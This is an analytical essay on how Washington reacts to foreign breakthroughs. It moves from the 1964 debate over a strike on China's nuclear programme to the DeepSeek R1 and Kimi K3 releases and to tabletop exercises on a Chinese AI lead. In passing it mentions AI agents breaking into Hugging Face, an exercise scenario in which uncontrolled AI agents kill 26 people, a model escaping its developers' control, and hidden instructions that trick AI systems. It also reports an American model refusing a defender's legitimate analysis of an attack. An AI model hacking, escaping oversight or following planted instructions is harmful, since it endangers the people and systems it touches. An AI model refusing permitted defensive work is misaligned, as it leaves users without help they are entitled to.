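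In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. A month earlier, William Foster, Kennedy's arms control director, had told a White House meeting that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities" (quoted in Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). In return, Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear China would become "more restrained", because countries without the bomb were the ones that shouted loudest.

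That left Washington to act alone or with Taiwan. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, compared four methods in the spring of 1964:

| Method | What it might achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US air strike with conventional bombs | Put the known plants out of action | Complete destruction would take many sorties, in an open attack on China |
| Air strike by Taiwan | Very little | Taiwan lacked the bombers, and nobody would believe that it had acted alone |
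| Agents already inside China | Nothing | The CIA had none who could do it |
| About 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by parachute | Wreck key parts of one plant | Several plants would need simultaneous raids, and China might attack Taiwan in return |

Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, had promoted the parachute raid on a visit to Washington in September 1963. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou by air without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials considered it feasible. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, wanted better intelligence first, and the two sides agreed to form a planning group.

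Burr and Richelson have good evidence that this went beyond what Bundy later dismissed as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for air strikes in December 1963, and a Taiwanese U-2 tried to fly an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running, since a running reactor would have ruled out bombing. But no president ordered an attack, and Kennedy died before his advisers had written a full analysis of its drawbacks.

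### The argument over a strike

That analysis was Robert Johnson's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). Johnson had already concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that the United States could devastate China but China could not reach the United States, so Beijing would probably keep its bombs to deter an attack. The threat was therefore too small to justify great political damage or high military risks.

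Robert Johnson's practical objections were harder to answer. Even with photographs of the whole country, analysts could not be sure that they had found every plant. A successful strike would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which the United States would have to decide whether to attack again, against better defences. If China hit Taiwan in return, Washington would have to escalate or leave the attack on its ally unanswered. Much of the world would see a white power keeping a non-white country weak. For a lasting result, the United States would also have to destroy China's research laboratories and probably kill its scientists, and Johnson pointed out that the laboratories might have no features that would identify them in photographs.

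He thought a secret raid was the most politically feasible option, though preferably in response to Chinese aggression. He also mentioned economic warfare, which would need only limited help from other countries.

Henry Rowen of the Defense Department found this view "excessively cheery". At a planning lunch on 17 September 1964, recorded by the White House aide Robert Komer, Rowen asked his colleagues to think 15 years ahead. Soviet power had grown enormously in the 15 years since the first Soviet test. By 1979 China might have crude intercontinental missiles, and the United States might have to spend $30 billion on missile defence. India could probably build a bomb within a year. A limited air attack on two plants would gain two to five years, which Rowen thought could be valuable.

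Robert Johnson replied that China was far behind where the Soviets had been in 1949, and that one attack would not be enough. His boss, Walt Rostow, argued that nuclear weapons had made Moscow more careful, and compared its conduct in the Berlin crisis of 1959–61 with its blockade of the city in 1948–49. There was also a risk that if the United States bombed Chinese plants, Egypt would feel free to bomb Israel's. Rowen admitted that he had compared the best case for a strike with the worst case for doing nothing.

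Rowen was nearly right about the missiles. China flew an intercontinental missile over its full range in May 1980. But Washington and Beijing had established diplomatic relations more than a year earlier, and the missile did not have the effect he had feared. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after the lunch rather than one.

### The decision and what followed

On 15 September, two days before that lunch, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test than to make an unprovoked attack alone, and he approved their recommendation the same day. They left open the possibility of a strike if the United States and China began fighting, and decided to approach Moscow again. On 25 September Dobrynin indicated to Bundy that the Soviet government already took the Chinese bomb for granted.

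It is hard to say how much the State Department's analysis mattered. The president received a short summary of its conclusions, but there is no sign that he read the full study. He was seven weeks from an election, running as the candidate of peace, and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. He might have refused a strike even if Rowen's arguments had been better.

Washington used publicity instead. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test a bomb, which made the test somewhat less dramatic, and East Asia outside Taiwan did not panic. The Johnson administration then tried harder to keep advanced technology from the Chinese programme, and later cited the prospect of Chinese missiles as part of its case for missile defences. It also pursued a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk had said in 1963 that American interest in such an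 agreement was "95%" because of China. The United States signed one in 1968, but China did not join it until 1992.

In February 1972, less than eight years after the test, President Nixon went to Beijing. The main reason was that both countries feared the Soviet Union, but Burr and Richelson think the bomb may have hastened the opening, because Nixon believed China's nuclear potential made a new approach necessary. Burr relates that Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department official, had argued in October 1963 that a modest Chinese force able to threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might suit American interests. In August 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. If the United States had bombed those sites five years earlier, Nixon would have found it much harder to get an invitation.

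### A data centre or a laboratory as the target

American officials held back in 1964 because they were unsure of the targets, feared retaliation, had no partner and expected the threat to grow slowly. These reasons would not all apply equally to a Chinese advance in AI.

A large data centre is probably easier to find than a secret reactor, since it needs big buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Destroying it might accomplish less, because a company can copy a trained AI model, unlike enriched uranium, and store it in several places. The loss of computing power would slow further training and limit how many copies could run, but how long this lasted would depend on how quickly China could replace the chips. A laboratory would be an even worse target, since Robert Johnson's point about research buildings applies even more strongly to an office full of programmers,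 who could carry on elsewhere.

The danger of retaliation is far greater now. In 1964 China had no nuclear weapons, and the most likely target of its retaliation was Taiwan. Today it has hundreds of warheads, and missiles that can reach American cities. Washington would also find it no easier to recruit a partner, since Moscow refused even when its own quarrel with Beijing was bitter.

The slow growth of the threat is the reason least likely to apply to AI. In 1964 even Rowen was worried about what China could do in 15 years, which left time for other policies to work. If a president believed that an AI lead would become decisive within months, a six-month delay could seem very valuable, and officials would have much less time to check whether that belief was true.

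## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two Chinese AI releases that surprised Washington

American officials have twice had to decide quickly what a Chinese AI release meant. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors and members of Congress in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 alarmed the White House in July 2026. Neither model put China ahead overall, but the two releases are the closest precedents for how the US would respond to a real Chinese lead, because both times politicians, companies and investors reacted before anyone could say how big the advance was.

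### What was new in R1, and what was already public

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers and can correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier but had kept its training method secret. R1 scored about as well as o1 on standard tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights (its trained parameters) and charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

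DeepSeek also published its training method. Its researchers started from V3, a conventional model they had finished a month earlier, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. The model attempted each problem several times, and a program marked the attempts. If four out of 16 were right, the training made the model slightly more likely to produce reasoning like that in the four, and less likely to produce reasoning like that in the other 12. The researchers trained one version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning, and it still learned to check its own work and to spend longer on harder problems.

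Little else about R1 should have surprised a specialist. DeepSeek had described the group-marking method in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and put a preview of the reasoning model online that November. In the last week of December, it reported that V3's final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Many people later took that figure for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI, though DeepSeek had written that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

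Investors reacted on 27 January, a month after the cost figure was published and a week after R1 was released. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day on fears that efficient models would need fewer chips, as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. The fears faded, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

These dates support the ChinaFile contributor who called the episode an attention failure. By the end of December anyone could download V3, read how DeepSeek had built it and try the preview of the reasoning model. With a few days' work, a specialist could have given the US government a fair idea of what was coming. Secrecy also played some part, because DeepSeek did not explain how it had trained the reasoning model until it released R1, and it had not disclosed how many chips it owned in total or how it had got them. Members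 of Congress soon began to ask about the chips.

According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, government testers examined R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. If that account is right, the problem was indecision as well as inattention.

Public accounts in both China and the United States made R1 look more surprising than it was. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere", in Liu and Widder's translation, while Senator Schumer spoke of a Sputnik moment. Both accounts left out the year of published papers that led up to R1.

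### The response to R1

The first US response was to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The US Navy told its personnel not to use it on 24 January, three days before the market fell. Texas banned the app from state-owned devices a week later, New York and Virginia followed in February, and two House members introduced a bill to do the same for federal devices. The bans made sense for the app, which sends what users type to servers in China, but they didn't affect the weights, which an American company could run on its own computers without sending anything abroad. Microsoft announced within days that it would host R1 for its customers.

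Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off all American AI trade and research with China. Most of Congress was more interested in chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 with reduced specifications so it could be sold legally in China, but the Commerce Department blocked those sales in October 2023. Nvidia then designed another reduced chip, the H20. In April 2025 the House committee on China accused the company of designing chips "while skirting US export controls", and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.

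Liu and Widder point out that this reasoning can be circular. American controls led Nvidia to make the downgraded chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and members of Congress took the result as a reason for more controls. Xinhua drew the opposite conclusion, saying DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold China back. Neither conclusion follows, because DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal, so R1 is weak evidence about what stricter rules would have done. Engineers who supported DeepSeek on the Chinese site Zhihu also noticed that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

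The Trump administration tightened the chip rules for about three months. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Less than a year after R1's release, Chinese companies could therefore apply to buy a better chip than the one DeepSeek had used to train R1. Trump loosened the rules mainly to preserve the trade truce that had ended that year's tariff fight.

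Trade concerns also delayed action against DeepSeek itself. In 2025 a committee from several US departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

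American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made new power plants and data centres in the United States more urgent. Companies paid for most of that construction, and Congress passed nothing like the education and science budgets of 1958.

### Kimi K3 and a lead of "weeks"

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It is one of the largest open-weight models ever, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and can take in a million tokens of text at once. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* reported that developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3's code for the front end of websites (the part users see) to that of every leading American model.

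K3's price was less of a shock than R1's had been. At roughly $12 per million tokens, K3 cost about as much as Anthropic's mid-range models and far more than Moonshot's earlier ones, though still some 40% less than competing American models. The commercial worry was about Chinese models in general. According to a CNBC count from early July, cited in Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*, Chinese models received 46.4% of the requests made through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, while American models received 35.7%. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that using Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had helped cut the company's AI bill nearly in half while its use of AI increased.

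Within days, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, and the evidence included a new Alibaba model. But the claim also had some support from Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. K3 beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks before, on the site's general text ranking.

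Arena is limited because it measures which of two answers people prefer. Voters can quickly see which web page looks better, but can't easily tell which model would complete a long task without going wrong. On 23 July Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, published a test of K3's ability to attack computer systems, which is harder to fake. They tested it partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

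| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First | Behind K3 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model ran its own code (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

A human expert needs around 20 hours for the simulated attack. These large differences fit the later estimates of a lag of several months much better than a lag of weeks. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, which is the right way to compare two countries' technology. But this comparison probably understates how useful K3 was to criminals, because K3 did not refuse to help build attack tools, whereas the American models on sale have safeguards against such requests.

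Those safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that same month, Hugging Face's security staff tried to use an American model to analyse the attack, but it classified the request as hacking and refused. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, so for some users a weaker Chinese model was already more useful.

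### The accusation of copying

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, White House science director Michael Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). On 22 July he accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The United States does not allow sales of the GB300 to Chinese companies.

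Kratsios published no evidence for either charge, and the timing casts some doubt on the first. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 1 July, so Moonshot would have had about two weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a "distillation teacher".

Two weeks does not completely rule out copying. Developers first train a large model on a huge amount of text for weeks or months, and K3 must have been through most of that before Fable came out. They then refine the model's behaviour on a much smaller set of selected examples, and they can add to that set late, so Moonshot could have included Fable's outputs. Moonshot might also have distilled older American models, and the timing would not be evidence against that. But the White House accused it of copying Fable, and on the public evidence that charge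 looks weak.

Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, citing the short interval between the two releases. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would take "all measures necessary" if Washington harmed its interests. CSET's translators noticed the tension between denying the practice and calling it common, though the two claims don't strictly contradict each other.

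Better evidence that distillation matters came four months later and concerned another company. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those defences would have been unlikely to delay a developer that did not learn from American models. The source is anonymous and the story is about Zhipu, so it does not prove that Moonshot used distillation. It does suggest that American companies can slow some Chinese rivals without a ban, by guarding their own products.

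### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Officials had been considering action against Chinese models since 2025 and had shelved most of it after objections within the government about the effect on markets. K3 revived these plans. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* and the two Just Security articles describe a long list, of which these were the main items:

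| Measure | Intended effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Make exports to the developer subject to licence | It restricts what the developer can buy, and Americans could still download its models |
| Emergency powers | Let the president restrict dealings involving Chinese models | Downloading a free file may involve no dealing with the Chinese company |
| Ban in government systems | Keep the models out of federal work | Private companies could carry on using them |
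| Commerce Department rule on foreign technology | Stop American companies from hosting the models or sending requests to China | Companies could challenge it in court, and published test results would be needed to defend it |
| Security warnings and legal liability | Persuade companies to drop the models themselves | Companies that save a lot of money may ignore warnings without evidence |

Officials most often threatened to use the Entity List, but Zhipu's case shows that a listing would do little to stop people from using a model. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Coinbase and Hugging Face were using its models, and two popular American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had built them in. A listing could still slow a developer's work on its next model by cutting off its supply of American technology.

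Emergency powers have a further legal problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions with foreigners, exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether courts would treat model weights the same way.

The practical obstacle grew on 27 July, when Moonshot published K3's weights as 96 files on Hugging Face. People can copy such files to other sites and share them directly, so regulators could not recall them with a later ban. A company can run the model in a data centre with no internet connection, where regulators cannot easily detect it. Engineers also retrain models on their own data, compress them or use them to train others, and after a few rounds it is hard to say whether the result is still Chinese.

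A ban would still have had some effect. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most users would rely on a company to run the model for them. Moonshot's licence already requires any such company with revenue of more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before it can sell access. A rule against hosting would reach a few large American providers and, through them, most American customers. It would do little to stop determined users with good hardware or anyone outside the United States.

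The security case for restricting Chinese models depends on how they are used. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These results are good reasons to keep Chinese models away from defence systems and power grids, but weaker reasons to stop a shop from using one to sort its invoices. The first Just Security article called for Washington to publish tests, set standards and then restrict models that failed. The second called for the same safety tests for every capable model, American or Chinese, and noted that Beijing already makes developers submit their models for approval before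 offering them to the Chinese public.

### The split in Washington

The administration's position shifted within a week. On 20 July Axios reported that it was considering broad restrictions on Chinese models. Four days later Kratsios defended open models and legitimate distillation, and narrowed the complaint to large-scale covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared that "open source is not open season on American IP" and said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible in such cases.

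David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, opposed a ban and accused the leading American laboratories of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. While others cited K3 as a reason to restrict Chinese companies, Sacks used it to argue for less regulation of American ones. He complained in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for government approval of new models. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block the release of models that failed independent safety tests.

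Businesses mostly sided with Sacks against a ban. A letter from 179 AI companies urged the government to preserve access to open models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later signed it. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban but wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said people should use excellent open models.

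All of these companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells a closed model that K3 undercut, start-ups save money by using Chinese models, and Nvidia sells the chips that others use to run them. OpenAI's signature is more telling, because it too sells closed models and would have gained customers from a ban. The companies' interests help explain why the administration found it hard to act, though they don't settle who was right. K3 divided the lobbyists, whereas after Sputnik nearly all the defence contractors, universities and armed services that lobbied Washington wanted more spending.

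### The chip rules of November

By the end of July the administration had announced no order, regulation or ban. The main new restrictions came in mid-November and concerned computing power. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American controls on physical exports did not clearly cover renting them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS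 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that a week later the bureau added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert chips. The seven companies, which do not include Moonshot or DeepSeek, provide computing services or belong to related businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

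The immediate cause of the rule was a scandal rather than K3, although Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had run Megaspeed, and Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict the company. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that Trump explained the delay by saying Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The quarrel was also visible in the official announcement. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a department to say about its own regulation.

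Pressure had also been building in Congress. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced in 2025, well before K3. K3 probably made the loophole harder to defend, but the rule might well have come without it.

The rule could affect Chinese AI more than any of the bans officials discussed in July. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, a chip shortage will have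 pushed Zhipu towards efficiency, as it did DeepSeek with R1.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

While officials argued about bans, Trump and Xi were holding a series of meetings. They had agreed in Beijing in May, two months before K3's release, to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the release cannot have caused the talks. It could have wrecked them, but China's Commerce Ministry asked for more dialogue on AI in the same statement that threatened countermeasures.

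Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and expected no new safeguards, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The next round of the dialogue is due in November.

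The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to the name, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, officials in Beijing could use the channel to contact Washington, but they would have no known duty to do so.

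In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such exchanges could make a later breakthrough less alarming, because each government would know more about how the other judged its models. They could also show a rival which abilities to look for, and this may be one reason progress has been slow.

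Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement afterwards that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Beijing's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for cooperation on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

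Bessent may have accurately reported something Xi said, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. Without a joint text, it is safer to treat the agreement as an American description of a conversation. Presidents Biden and Xi had already publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major military operations would go much further and be harder to check, since an outsider watching a drone strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

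Trump also used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought he had gained little from the year's three summits. They may be right about AI too, but the talks continued despite K3, the distillation dispute and new chip controls, which has some value. The presidents planned to meet a fourth time in Miami in December.

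### Whether the shocks changed policy

R1 hardened American policy for a few months, but the administration then reversed most of the changes. The effect of K3 is harder to separate from other events in 2026. The threat to ban Chinese models softened within days, the chip rules tightened in November mainly because of Megaspeed, and talks with Beijing continued on the course the two presidents had set in May. K3 seems to have made existing disputes more urgent without changing the direction of policy.

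Washington may have stayed calm because the United States was still ahead. Testers found within a week that K3 was well behind at cyberattack, and no official had to plan for a Chinese model that was better at everything. If that is why Washington stayed calm, the two episodes are a poor guide to a real breakthrough, which would bring a much harsher response.

Officials may instead have held back because they feared the consequences of acting. Beijing could retaliate, the president wanted to keep the trade truce, and American companies had come to depend on cheap Chinese models. The decision to leave DeepSeek off the Entity List fits this explanation better, because the committee had already judged the company a security risk. These concerns would remain if China took the lead. If the best model in the world were Chinese and American companies were free to use it, a ban would put them at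 a bigger disadvantage than it would have in July 2026.

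## Exercises in which officials face a Chinese lead in AI

Neither R1 nor Kimi K3 forced American officials to deal with a Chinese model that was better than any American one. The closest evidence on how they might react comes from tabletop exercises, in which a small group debates how to respond to an imaginary crisis and then deals with what happens next. In the exercise most directly relevant to AGI, players' recommendations ranged from speeding up the American programme to reaching an understanding with Beijing. Their choices depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage.

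RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran that exercise in its Day After AGI series. Girven, who works on the series, says RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists technological surprise among the events the government should have plans for.

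In the two-hour sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, when politics is otherwise much as it is today. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and agree on advice for the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again.

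### Two Moonshots: race or make a deal

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

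China therefore never takes the lead in this scenario. The players debated what would happen if it did, but they had to decide how to respond to a Chinese plan and an American claim. The plan's $200 billion would also seem less dramatic today, because four American companies intended to spend more than three times that amount in 2026 alone. It is still far more than any Chinese company has announced.

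Both pieces of news could be wrong. A 12-month deadline might be only an aspiration, and a company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to have an established way of working with the companies that build advanced AI. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some of their ideas, such as giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, went further than anything Washington did about R1 or K3.

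Players disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, with measures ranging from tighter chip controls to sabotage. Those who put safety first would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an "entente" with Beijing.

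These are separate judgements. Someone who expects the first AGI to give its owner a permanent lead, and also thinks it might escape control, has a strong reason to race and a strong reason to stop. Someone who doubts both has little reason to risk a confrontation or offer Beijing major concessions, and might be content with more research money and better intelligence. So to predict what a real administration would do, it would help to know what its members believed about the technology as well as how hawkish they were on China.

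The players' sense of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require an AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly it could become superhuman. A Chinese AGI that met the first definition might need years of use in factories, laboratories and the armed forces before it changed the balance of power, whereas under the second the first few weeks could matter most. Two officials could agree on every fact in a briefing and still recommend opposite policies, much as Robert Johnson and Henry Rowen did over the Chinese bomb in 1964.

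### Secrecy, allies and blame

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which it reported on in March 2026, China deploys an AI system for cyber operations before the United States has one. The players did not settle what to tell allies or how much to disclose publicly.

There are good reasons both to warn others and to stay silent. Allies and private companies run many of the networks that such a system could attack, and they can't defend themselves against something they don't know about. But a warning might show Beijing how Washington had found out, and a public warning could cause a panic before anyone had a defence to offer. Eisenhower faced the same problem with the U-2 after Sputnik. Rusk's advance announcement of the Chinese test in 1964 did little harm because China was about to announce the bomb itself, but a government with a secret way into other countries' computers would want to keep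 it hidden.

A third RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, concerns a cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. It does not assume a Chinese lead, but the players first asked whether China was responsible. If it was, they would consider the attack an act of war and want a response strong enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly do both. In the second turn, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control.

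Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive action. This would be especially dangerous after a Chinese breakthrough, because officials who had just learned that China had the world's best AI would probably suspect Beijing first. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

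### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot released K3, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of the House homeland security committee and the House committee on China. One subject of the exercise, according to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), was the consequences for the US homeland if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled that April, is especially good at finding flaws in software.

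The scenario in CSIS's *Red Kraken* begins in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan. A bipartisan group of members played Washington. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken and trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and AI systems that hidden instructions can trick. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

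| Move | US defence | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread between traditional infrastructure and AI systems | West Coast ports, disrupted for about three to five days |
| 2 | Main transport hubs protected, key commercial services exposed | Ports again, along with logistics software and IT suppliers |
| 3 | Still spread widely | Undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to plan shipments |

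Even a three-day delay could matter in a Taiwan crisis, because American forces and munitions would have to pass through those ports. Red Kraken was trying to buy time for China while Washington worked out whether the disruption was a signal or the start of a war, and it did not need to do permanent damage to achieve that.

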